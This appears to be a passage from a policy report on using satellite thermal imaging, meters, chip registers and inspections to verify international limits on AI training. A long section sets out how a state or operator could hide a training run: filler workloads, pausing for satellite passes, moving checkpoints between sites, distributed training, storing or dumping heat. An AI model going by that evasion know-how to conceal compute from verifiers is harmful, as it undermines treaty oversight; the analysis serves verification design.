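| Move heat to other parts of the site | Send it to a river, a heating network or a neighbouring plant |

Batch recycle lets a plant that makes reactor fuel enrich uranium further with the same equipment. The stages keep running, so the roofs stay warm. Bernstein considered this difficult at a large diffusion plant, because such plants change slowly. A data centre operator can make the equivalent switch in minutes by ceasing to serve a model on some of the chips and loading a training job.

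Changes to the roof matter much less than they did at Portsmouth. Only about 0.1% of a modern data hall's heat escapes through its roof, so resurfacing it, as workers did at the Yongbyon reactor, would conceal very little. Coating the cooling equipment could hide more. In images from sensors like Landsat's, a coating that lowered emissivity by 10% could cancel most of the 10 °C contrast of a working chiller. HotSat-2 works at shorter wavelengths, where the same coating would shift the reading by only 2 or 3 °C.

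### Filling the quiet periods

Filler load is work that an operator runs on idle chips to keep a site's power draw steady. If a site draws the same power before, during and after a training run, its heat record doesn't show when the run started or ended.

Electricity for this is cheap compared with the site. Keeping 100 MW of computing equipment busy for 90 days uses

100 MW × 24 hours × 90 days = 216 GWh,

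which costs about $13 million at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. Cooling might add a fifth to that. On the other hand, idle equipment would still have drawn 20–25% of full power, so the extra cost of filling is nearer $10 million before cooling. Epoch AI's cost model puts the site itself at about $3.8 billion.

Running meaningless calculations to hide a training run wastes the chips' time, which is worth far more than the electricity. Spread over five years, the cost of the site is about $190 million for every 90 days. Serving paying users produces the same heat and brings in revenue, so a company with enough customers can disguise a run with its ordinary business instead.

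The filler also doesn't have to match the run's power exactly. Nobody has shown that a satellite can detect a 12% change in a data centre's load, so the filler could be off by that much without creating a false start date. Hiding a run from a power meter at the site would be harder, because the operator would also have to disguise the run's cadence.

Filler works only where the rules allow some computing and forbid or limit the rest, as most proposals for AI agreements would. It cannot hide that a site exists, how large it is or that it is running, so it would not help under an agreement that required the site to stay shut, as some proposals for enrichment plants did.

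The operator also has to displace the filler when a run starts. If the filler was work for real customers, those customers have to go elsewhere, wait longer or pay more, and they may notice. This would be awkward for an operator with a single full site, but one with several sites could move the customers' work to another.

### Pausing work when a satellite passes

An operator could instead cut load when a satellite can see the site. The best public evidence on how fast AI clusters can do this comes from demand-response trials, in which large electricity users cut their consumption when the grid is short of power.

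*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial on 256 Nvidia A100 chips at a commercial data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. On 1 and 3 May 2025 the cluster cut its power by 25% over 15 minutes, held it there for three hours and took another 15 minutes to come back up. In consultation with industry partners, the team had labelled each job with the slowdown a user might accept, from none to 50%. The control software then limited the chips' power, gave some jobs fewer chips and paused others. It saved a checkpoint before pausing a training job, and the team treated the lost time as negligible because such jobs often run for days or weeks.

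A later trial in London was faster. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) report in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* that a 130-kilowatt cluster of newer Nvidia chips shed about 30% of its load within 40 seconds of an unannounced request. The cluster also held cuts of 10–40% for two to ten hours while high-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed.

Most of the people who ran these trials work for Emerald AI, which makes the control software. The London cluster also drew less than a 700th of the power of a 100 MW site, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a large site would also have to coordinate its cooling and electrical systems. Still, the basic controls are standard features of the chips and the job-scheduling software, so a large site could very likely slow down or pause within minutes.

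Neither trial switched off a whole cluster, and cuts of this size would not make a working site look idle. Load is hard to estimate from thermal images, so a drop from 100 MW to 60 MW might not show. Even if the operator paused every job, the equipment would still draw 20–25% of full power unless someone switched it off, so a 100 MW site would still give off 20–25 MW of heat.

Avoiding Landsat alone would delay a run only slightly, because the satellites' schedule is public and their daytime passes come eight days apart. If an operator shut everything down for three hours around each daytime pass, the site would lose three hours in every 192, or 1.6% of its computing time, and a 90-day run would take about a day and a half longer. Avoiding the night passes as well would double the loss.

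Stopping the run whenever a satellite passes becomes unworkable as satellites multiply. SatVu's planned constellation could pass over a site up to 20 times a day, so stopping for even an hour each time could leave only four hours a day for computing. Most passes would probably not photograph the site, but an operator can predict when a satellite will pass much more easily than where its camera will point, so a cautious operator would have to assume that any pass might.

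Repeated shutdowns would also show up in the grid operator's records. The utilities in Phoenix asked for gradual ramps because sudden changes in a large load can disturb the grid, and a site that dropped 100 MW every eighth morning would stand out. In a closed country, however, outsiders could not see those records.

An irregular load is becoming less suspicious in itself. In September 2026 Emerald AI, Google and Nvidia launched an alliance to promote data centres that adjust their demand to conditions on the grid. Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, lists ways to do this, including shifting computing work, discharging storage and using generators paired with the site. In London, Williams and colleagues also had the cluster follow a signal that changed every five minutes with the grid's carbon intensity. An analyst who saw a site cool down and warm up again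 would have to consider whether it was responding to a hot afternoon, a windy night or a power-plant failure before concluding that the operator was hiding something.

Some of these adjustments change how much power a site draws from the grid without changing how much heat it gives off. Mughees and colleagues describe a transmission fault in Northern Virginia in July 2024 that caused data centres to switch to their own backup supplies, which removed about 1.5 GW of demand from the grid. A similar fault in July 2026 removed more than 3 GW. In a grid record, this looks as if many data centres stopped work together, but a site on backup power can keep computing and giving off heat.

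### Moving work between large sites

Operators can also move work between sites. Williams and colleagues tested this with two identical clusters of 80 H100s, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago. They limited the power of the Ashburn chips for three hours, and a load balancer sent some of the requests to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kilowatts. Users in Ashburn would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for an answer to begin. The paper describes this as moving 10% of "live inference traffic", but a benchmarking program generated the requests. The test still shows that inference can move hundreds of kilometres with little effect on users. An operator would need to do this to free one site for training without losing customers.

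An operator can also move a training run, though less smoothly, by stopping it, copying the latest checkpoint and restarting it elsewhere. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, the checkpoint might be about 6 terabytes, which a link of 100 gigabits a second would carry in eight minutes. A 90-day run that spent 30 days at each of three sites would leave no 90-day record at any of them.

Operators can also train a model at several sites at once. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls training in a single large data centre "easily detectable" and describes two alternatives. Large companies can spread a run across their own distant clusters, and communities of smaller participants can pool their chips over the internet.

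Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses an extreme version of the corporate approach, a 10 GW run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites form a ring linked by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. Each site holds a copy of the model and processes its share of a batch of data in about five seconds, then exchanges results with the others. Light travels the length of the network in only 24 milliseconds. Most of the delay comes from the volume of data, and with enough fibre the exchange takes under a quarter of a second. The run would therefore last at most 5% longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

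Google has already split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power, because distributing a run adds points of failure, complicates the software and requires more permits.

The 23 sites would each have between 300 and 800 MW of capacity, so none would be hard to find, but an analyst could no longer link a run to a particular site. A run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP would take one site with 100 MW of IT power about 90 days, but four such sites could finish it in about 23 days. Dating each building would not reveal which ones had worked together.

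Newer methods loosen the connection further. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a way to divide a run among groups of chips called learners. Each learner trains its own copy of the model without waiting for the others, and the others continue if one fails. Once enough learners have sent pieces of their copies to a central program, it merges whatever has arrived and sends the result back.

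The method is designed for reliability. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, a conventional system that could drop its broken parts spent 58% of its capacity on useful work, while one with 16 learners spent 93%. But the method would also let an operator shut down one site for a day while the run continued elsewhere, so a drop in one building's heat would not mean that the run had paused.

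### Spreading a run over small sites

To hide the buildings themselves, an operator would need much smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider splitting 100,000 H100s among 20 data centres of 5,000 each. They estimate that each site would use about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. At the 1.75 kW per chip used earlier, each would use nearly 9 MW. Both figures are below the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites become reliable.

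How much this would slow a run depends on the connections. Scher and Thiergart suppose that the split costs 30% more than a central site, and argue that a state could easily afford that, but they offer the figure as an illustration. A rough rule comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). In published experiments with DiLoCo, the method that the Google team later extended, going from one node to eight had the same effect on the model as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs as much again, then

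extra computing factor = 1.5^(log₈ N),

where N is the number of nodes. For 20 sites the factor is 1.8, so a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would take about 52 days instead of 29. For 10,000 nodes it is 6. Dedicated fibre would avoid most of this loss, but someone would have to lay it.

At the extreme, an operator could spread a run across thousands of small nodes. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require registration of any cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s. A cluster just below that size draws about 28 kilowatts, roughly what 25 American homes use, and no thermal satellite could pick it out. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulated training on such nodes over ordinary internet connections and found that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about three times as much as in one place. The hardware for a run at the draft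 treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would cost less than $2 million.

The cost rises steeply for larger runs. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a distributed run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $3.8 billion. Because each node can hold only a small model, the operator would have to train it on far more data than is efficient, and the result would be about as good as a well-planned conventional run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. For the same money, an operator could build an ordinary site with 100 MW of IT power and perform 4 × 10^26 FLOP there in three months, while Rahman allows up to two years for the distributed run.

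These estimates go well beyond current experience. The largest run of this kind that Rahman cites, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the simulation extrapolates some effects to 250 times as many copies of the model as anyone has tested. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet-based runs used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs. Internet-based runs had been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, so the gap would close in five or six years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because small projects would struggle to gather enough chips, though a government would not have that problem.

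A run spread across many small sites could still be exposed by its staff. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) summarises Rahman's work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced the draft treaty. In response to the simulation, MIRI proposed limiting the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed. It expects this to nearly double the cost of evasion and multiply the number of nodes by five. A frontier-scale network would then need tens of thousands of nodes, and any technician who visited one could report it. MIRI has an interest in showing that its treaty would work, but its point about staff is sound, because a single guarded data centre is easier to keep secret than 10,000 rented rooms.

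### Storing electricity and heat

Batteries can keep a site's power draw from tracking what its computers are doing, but their usefulness depends almost entirely on how long they have to last. Filling a 30 MW dip for one second takes 30 megajoules, or about 8 kilowatt-hours, which is less than an electric car's battery holds. Supplying 100 MW for the eight days between Landsat passes takes 19 GWh, more than two million times as much.

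Operators have legitimate reasons to smooth fast swings in power draw. Mughees and colleagues describe how storage in the racks and backup supplies can absorb these swings before they reach the grid. As more sites install this storage, the training cadence may disappear from some grid measurements even if no one means to hide it.

Batteries do nothing to hide a site from a thermal satellite, however, because the computers turn the electricity into heat whether it comes from the grid or from a battery. To keep the cooling equipment cool while the computers run, an operator would have to store the heat. Cold water is the obvious medium. A tonne of water takes up 42 megajoules as it warms by 10 °C, so the amounts are as follows:

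| What the store has to cover | Energy | Water warmed by 10 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 30 MW for one second | 8 kWh | 0.7 tonnes |
| 100 MW for one hour | 100 MWh | 8,600 tonnes |
| 100 MW for six hours | 600 MWh | 51,000 tonnes |
| 100 MW for eight days | 19 GWh | 1.6 million tonnes |

The water needed to absorb an hour's heat would fit in a tank 20 metres high and 23 metres across. An ordinary large cooling system could include a tank that size, and a few of them could cover several hours. Eight days would take 192 tanks. Ice would need only about an eighth as much water to absorb the same heat, but the chillers would have to release that heat outdoors beforehand to make the ice.

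A store therefore delays the release of heat without reducing it. If the coolers stop for an hour, they have to work 10% harder for the next ten hours to catch up. An operator who knew the schedule of a single satellite could stop the coolers during each pass, which could hide that the site is running without interrupting the computing. If satellites passed every 72 minutes on average, the coolers would have little time to catch up. The tanks would also be visible in optical images, although an analyst might take them for a normal part of the cooling system.

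### Putting the heat somewhere else

Operators cannot use insulation to keep the heat inside the building. A 10 MW hall with 2,000 square metres of floor and a 10-metre ceiling contains about 24 tonnes of air. If the cooling stopped, 10 MW would warm that air by about 0.4 °C every second. The racks and walls would absorb some of the heat, but the chips would still have to shut down within minutes.

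Putting the hall underground would hide its roof, its size and perhaps its purpose, but the operator would still have to remove the heat, because rock conducts it slowly. Granite has a thermal conductivity of about 2.5 watts per metre per degree. Through 20 metres of granite, a hall 30 °C warmer than the surface would lose just under 4 watts per square metre, so getting rid of 100 MW that way would take a ceiling of about 27 square kilometres. The operator would therefore need pipes or shafts to the surface, with equipment there to release the heat. An analyst might find that equipment and not know what it served. The excavation would also produce spoil, and the hall would need a power supply.

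An operator can hide heat better in water than in rock, if there is enough water. At Yongbyon, a 25 MW reactor left a visible patch of open water in a small frozen river. A river carrying 1,000 tonnes of water a second would warm by only 0.02 °C if it absorbed 100 MW of heat and mixed completely, though the water near the outlet would be several degrees warmer before it mixed. A still pond would be a poor choice, because by Zhang's estimate for reactors it would need 20 to 80 hectares of surface, or 20 to 80 Landsat pixels.

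Some operators could supply their waste heat to homes. On a cold day, 100 MW could heat about 20,000 homes that each need 5 kilowatts and would be warm anyway. Demand for heat would nearly vanish in summer, so the site would still need its own cooling equipment, but that equipment might stand idle in the cold months, when its plume would be easiest to see.

A neighbouring power plant can also hide a data centre's heat. A gas plant that generates 1,000 MW at 35% efficiency gives off nearly 1,900 MW of waste heat, and a 100 MW data centre beside it would add only about 5%. Companies have good reasons to build beside gas plants, and Epoch AI's 10 GW example put all 23 sites next to existing ones with spare capacity. But many of those plants have spare capacity because they seldom run. The largest on the list, Rock Springs in Maryland, generates only 2% of what it could in a year. If a data centre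 took up the rest, the plant would go from nearly always idle to nearly always running, and its exhaust would show roughly when the data centre opened.

### Which questions each method defeats

The methods differ in which of the five questions they leave unanswerable and in what they cost. In this table the most useful to an operator come first, judged by how much they conceal for the money:

| Method | What a satellite could no longer establish | Main cost or limit |
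|---|---|---|
| Filling with other work | Since when; whether it is training | About $13 million for 90 days, or nothing if the work pays |
| Spreading a run over large sites | Which sites' dates belong to the run | Up to 5% more time, with dedicated fibre |
| Pausing for satellite passes | Whether it is running; since when | 1.6% of computing time against Landsat by day, far more against many satellites |
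| Storing heat in water | Whether it is running; since when | Hours at most |
| Spreading a run over small sites | All five | About three times the cost at 10^25 FLOP, and many people who know |
| Underground halls and water cooling | Whether it exists; how large it is | Construction cost; the heat still has to come out |
| Batteries | Nothing | Useful only against meters |

The order in the table would change with the rules. If the rules banned all large computing sites, filler would be useless and small sites would rank first. Few operators would use any method other than filler if the rules allowed serving but restricted training.

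Proposals for governing AI commonly assume, as Rahman writes, that "Frontier-scale datacenters cannot be hidden", because they take up too much space and power. This is mostly true of the buildings. A site for 100,000 H100s has to get rid of about 175 MW of heat, and every way of doing so leaves equipment, warm water or vapour somewhere outside. Some of that equipment is hard to recognise, as at Amazon's standard halls, but hiding such a site from a government that was looking for it would take great effort and some luck.

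An operator can still hide a large run from satellites without hiding the building, provided the building has a permitted use. The run can take place at a known site, on chips that were serving users the week before, and the heat will look the same. For most operators this would also be by far the cheapest option. Scher and Thiergart, who were thinking mainly of small secret sites, concluded that verifiers should track chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding data centres.

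## What satellites can add to meters, inspections and chip records

Governments could track AI chips from the factory, because Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced ones. They propose a register of chips and their owners, with inspectors to count the chips in each data centre and cameras to show whether anyone moves them later. The register would show how many chips a site holds, which satellite images can't. But it would be incomplete at first, because companies have already sold millions of chips that no government has tracked. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Satellites could help search for the buildings that hold the untracked chips.

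### Five proposals for checking an AI agreement

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues described ten verification methods and sorted them by how much cooperation each needs from the suspected state. Satellites, whistleblowers, and energy, customs and financial records need little or none. Inspections need the state's permission, and chips that report their own location need rules on hardware. They called infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres because heat is difficult to mask, though they also listed ways to hide it, such as pumping it into a large body of water. Later evidence supports a weaker claim. A sharp thermal image can show warm cooling equipment at a very large computing site, but an insulated hall barely warms its own roof.

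Scher and Thiergart rate satellite imagery as highly feasible and ready for use in under a year, but they doubt that it can distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give satellites a smaller role. They propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify an agreement without the others:

- security features built into the chips
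- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Baker and colleagues list satellite images as one of 15 supplements to these layers. They consider the supplements too narrow or too easy to evade to rely on, and would use satellites only to look for undeclared data centres. In practice the layers and supplements overlap, since an intelligence service would use its own satellites too.

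In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that satellites and other unilateral methods can show in broad terms how a state is investing in computing and power. To check compliance with rules about what the computers do, they rely on cooperation and special hardware installed in data centres. They deliberately assume that splitting training across many sites will lose little efficiency, so their checks have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

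The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on satellites more than the other recent proposals do, at least for finding sites. An accompanying rating of 11 methods for locating chip clusters lists satellite and aerial images as "very useful" for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more and somewhat useful at 1,000, but lists no use for them at 100 or below. Once inspectors have located the chips, the treaty relies on continuous on-site checks instead.

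| Proposal | Role of satellites | Main evidence about what the chips are doing |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Find hidden sites, especially by their heat | Inspections, probably with chips that log their activity |
| Scher and Thiergart | Support a search that starts from chip records | Chip counts, sample reruns of declared work, limits on connections between chips |
| Baker and colleagues | Pick out suspect sites for inspection | Six layers of technical and staff-based checks |
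| Harack and colleagues | Show the broad shape of investment | Verification hardware in data centres |
| Scher and colleagues | Find large sites and check declarations | Inspectors, cameras, meters and chip controls |

None of the five relies on satellites to show that a site is training a model.

### How large a site could stay hidden?

The proposals differ most on whether satellites could find a site that a state wanted to hide. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips (about 9 MW), but that looking for data centres might be effective if only sites above 50,000 chips (about 88 MW) mattered. A year later, Aaron Scher of MIRI, the first author of both papers, wrote with colleagues that intelligence services could probably locate sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 18 MW). These conversions assume 1.75 kilowatts per chip, so the main uncertainty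 is about sites between roughly 10 and 90 MW.

The more optimistic view is probably right for ordinary buildings in that range. There is some evidence for it in the classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample. But those sites were presumably not disguised, so the result tells us little about whether satellites could detect a data centre that a state built underground or inside an old factory. Scher and Thiergart had in mind an opponent like this, willing to spend billions of dollars to escape detection. The later estimate also assumes that intelligence services would combine images with other evidence, such as power records and interviews with technicians.

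More efficient chips will make the search harder. Epoch AI's projection for Google Omaha in 2028 implies about 229,000 H100-equivalents per 100 MW of IT power. At that ratio, a cluster of 10,000 would need only about 4.4 MW for computing, or 5 to 6 MW with cooling and other overheads. That is below the 10 MW at which satellite detection is thought to become reliable. The draft treaty would ban research into more efficient AI chips, partly because they make a data centre easier to conceal.

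Satellites can be useful even when they find nothing, because avoiding them takes extra work and more people. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater. It might have to hire one of the few companies that have done this before, and any of the company's staff could report the project. Without satellites, the state could put up an ordinary building and tell fewer people.

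### What an alert is worth

Suppose a verifier has 1,000 candidate sites, five of which are hidden AI data centres. Assume also that the satellite method flags 80% of hidden data centres and wrongly flags 2% of the other sites. These rates are rather generous to the method.

| | Hidden data centres | Other sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |
| Alerts | 4 | About 20 | About 24 |
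| No alert | 1 | About 975 | About 976 |

The chance that a flagged site is a hidden data centre is therefore

(0.80 × 5) / (0.80 × 5 + 0.02 × 995) = 4 / 23.9 ≈ 17%.

About five in six alerts are false, even though the method wrongly flags only one innocent site in 50. The number of alerts is not evidence of cheating either, because the verifier would expect about 20 alerts even if there were no hidden data centres, and could easily get 24 by chance.

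The alerts are still useful for choosing where to send inspectors. Twenty visits to flagged sites would find three of the five hidden data centres on average, while twenty visits to sites picked at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding even one.

The result depends heavily on what the other 995 sites are. If 200 of them were ordinary data centres that looked just like AI ones, the method would flag about 160 of those 200, and only about one alert in 45 would be correct. Scher and Thiergart's doubt about telling the two kinds apart therefore matters more than image sharpness.

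A second source can remove most of the false alerts if its errors have different causes. If electricity records also flagged 80% of hidden data centres and 2% of other sites, independently of the images, both sources would flag about 3.2 hidden data centres and 0.4 other sites. Eight out of nine double alerts would then be correct. A second satellite image would help much less, because a refrigerated warehouse with rows of fans on its roof will look like a data centre in both images.

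A mistake could do great harm, because the draft treaty would allow cyberattacks or military strikes, as a last resort, on a site if there were credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence. A satellite alert with a 17% chance of being right should not count as credible evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous signs in steps, beginning with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation.

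### From an alert to an inspection

The draft treaty provides for "challenge inspections" of suspected sites, an idea it takes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Meanwhile, other parties could watch the site and search any vehicle that left. Each state would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, so if all 24 alerts in the example came from one country, clearing them would require more inspections than the treaty allows in a year.

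This procedure works much better for exposing a hidden building than a hidden training run. Nobody could quietly remove 10,000 chips in a day, since they would fill about 1,250 servers of eight chips each. But an operator can stop a run within minutes and copy its latest checkpoint to another site. Inspectors sent to a known data centre after a suspicious thermal image might then find it serving users, as its owner had declared.

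The draft treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Apparently, either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's executive council votes against it. The draft treaty would work better with a similar rule, although the two governments might then refuse to sign.

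Nuclear inspectors already use satellites in this way. According to Wasil and colleagues, the IAEA routinely uses images to check what states have told it and to plan its visits. It also acts on intelligence from governments. In 1993 such intelligence led the agency to demand a special inspection at Yongbyon, but North Korea refused and announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors did not get in, although the images had helped the agency decide where to look and the refusal was itself a warning.

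When inspectors can visit a site, one visit can make many later ones unnecessary. Scher and colleagues suggest checking aluminium smelters, which use as much power as large data centres, in case someone has converted one. Once inspectors have confirmed that a site is still a smelter, satellite images can show any new cooling equipment or construction, and inspectors don't need to return until such a change appears. The same applies to most of the 20 false alerts in the example. It doesn't apply to a working AI data centre, where the operator can switch to different work without any change visible from outside.

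### Declarations and rules against concealment

Satellites can also check what a state declares about its data centres. They are best at revealing whole buildings missing from the declaration. Checking a site's declared power is harder, because estimates from cooling equipment are often wrong by 40%. A state that understated a site's capacity by a fifth would probably escape notice, and an honest state could appear to have understated it. At Google Omaha, for example, the estimate from the cooling towers is more than twice the IT power that Epoch AI lists, so an accurate declaration would have appeared to leave out half the site's power.

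The draft treaty takes its rules against interference and deliberate concealment from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, one of the SALT I agreements. Scher and colleagues point to similar language in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the 1996 nuclear test ban and the 2010 New START treaty.

The rule against interference would transfer easily to AI, since blinding a satellite with a laser is the same act whatever the satellite is observing. The rule against concealment would be much harder to apply, because an operator can give a commercial reason for choices that might also hide a training run, such as putting a data centre beside a power station, cooling it with river water or filling idle chips with other work. A camouflage net over a missile silo, by contrast, has no innocent purpose. But intent can be unclear at nuclear sites too. At Yongbyon, outside analysts could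 not tell whether the reactor building's new roof was meant to hide heat.

Requiring states to assist satellite monitoring might be better. The START I treaty made the United States and the Soviet Union share almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, and the information needed to interpret it. An AI agreement could similarly require operators of large sites to disclose their cooling designs and run the sites at agreed loads, including zero, while satellites took pictures. Analysts would then have the reference images they now lack.

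### A shutdown is easier to check than a permitted use

Sustained heat from a data centre's cooling equipment contradicts a state's declaration that the site is shut. But it doesn't help check a declaration that the site is serving users, because an analyst should expect heat whether that declaration is true or false.

Even a poor sensor could be useful for checking a shutdown. Suppose that it misses a running site in half of its usable images, as Landsat did with the Yongbyon reactors, and that each miss has a separate cause. The chance that five images in a row would all miss a running site is then

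0.5^5 = 1/32, or about 3%.

With Landsat, five usable images would take around 80 days.

A shutdown check would still need night images or reference images of the same site when idle, because sunshine can make idle equipment look warm. At Portsmouth, even a building with nearly all its machinery off was much warmer than its surroundings. An operator could also run the site between images, and a site with 100 MW of IT power would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about five hours.

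Under the draft treaty, if inspectors cannot establish that chips are doing only permitted work, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices must keep checking that they stay off. Scher and Thiergart object that this is expensive, because the chips could be doing valuable work.

They prefer to limit what the chips can do. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text answers to users, but not the results that chips must exchange during a large training run. Inspectors could then check the cables, in person and with cameras, instead of the computing. A satellite could not see these connections, and the limit might not work for images or video, which take more data than text.

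### What a meter at the boundary adds

A meter on a site's electricity supply works continuously and in all weather, so it would detect a five-hour run that satellites missed. It could also show to the minute when the load changed. In simulations, frequent meter readings were enough to identify most training runs by the rhythm of their power use, even when the operator tried to disguise them.

Small loads would still matter. Suppose a data centre declared to be shut draws 0.5 MW for lighting, security and pumps. At 1.75 kilowatts per chip, the same power could run about 290 H100s, which would perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, six times the draft treaty's limit. To rule this out, inspectors would have to check what uses the power, or disconnect the chips and seal the supply.

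At a working site, the meter total is too imprecise to enforce such a low limit. Under the same assumptions as before, a run of 10^24 FLOP on H100s uses about 490 MWh. The site with 100 MW of IT power would use 216,000 MWh in 90 days, so the forbidden run would be about 0.2% of the total. Good commercial meters have errors of about 0.2% to 0.5%.

Baker and colleagues would therefore combine the sensors with a check on the work itself. The operator would declare every computation, and the verifier would rerun a sample on computers both sides trusted. It would then compare the total declared work with the amount estimated from the sensor readings. Baker and colleagues expect this to suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly large error. Keeping the error smaller might require a sensor on each chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

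Satellites can help show whether a meter covers the whole site. A grid meter at one substation does not record electricity from on-site gas turbines or from another substation. Turbines, substations and new halls are visible from above, as the surplus turbines at Colossus were. If the cooling equipment grew much warmer while the meter showed no change, inspectors would have good reason to look for another supply, though hot weather could also warm the equipment.

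### Cost, secrecy and who may see the images

Satellite images are cheap compared with most of the other checks. Monthly optical images of 1,000 sites, each covering five square kilometres, would cost about $0.9 million a year at $15 per square kilometre and $18 million at $300. Analysts' pay and thermal images would add to the cost, but the total would probably still be small compared with the cost of a single large data centre.

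Satellite images also reveal fewer secrets than an inspection would. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between the openness that verification needs and the secrecy that states want. A picture of a roof doesn't contain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are its most valuable part, but it does help to identify a target for attack. Baker and colleagues think states could accept that risk, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

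Military and intelligence data centres are the hardest to monitor. At sensitive sites, the draft treaty would allow less physical access and use more automated checks. Satellite images would then matter more at the sites where outsiders know least about the equipment inside.

States would not all see the same evidence. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort and receive everything the treaty's technical body collected. Countries without advanced satellites would have to rely on others. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country might trust the United States to catch China cheating, and China to catch the United States. That is reasonable as long as the two remain rivals, but it would not protect anyone if both cheated and neither wanted to expose the other.

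Intelligence services may also refuse to publish their best images, because doing so would reveal how good their satellites are. Commercial images are usually less detailed, but they may be more useful for a public accusation, because a government can show them to everyone and independent analysts can challenge its interpretation. An international agency could buy the same images directly, although governments can restrict what the companies they license may sell.

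### Where talks stand in late 2026

No international agreement yet limits the size of training runs, so these arrangements are all still proposals. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their proposed treaty did not exist.

The main talks open to all countries are at the United Nations. In June 2026 its scientific panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", and governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent oversight, credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness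 about serious incidents. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

Satellites would add little to a framework of that kind, because testing a model requires access to it and incident reports come from the company or government involved. Satellites would become useful only if governments also agreed to limit the location, size or operating times of large data centres.

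Industry and governments are divided over whether to accept such limits. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. In September, technology executives convened by President Donald Trump signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation.

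Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of GPUs that several countries could share, which would be easier to verify. Harack and colleagues consider agreements to pool resources verifiable today, because members can normally see how a joint institution uses what they contribute.

They are less optimistic about rules on what data centres compute. They judge that states could not verify such rules now but could after five years of serious work, well beyond Guterres's deadline. If governments agreed on limits within the year, they would have to begin with existing methods, mainly satellite images, chip registers, inspectors and whistleblowers. With these, they could find most large sites and count the chips inside. Inspectors would at first need close access to the machines to establish what the chips were computing, or the owners would have to switch the machines off.
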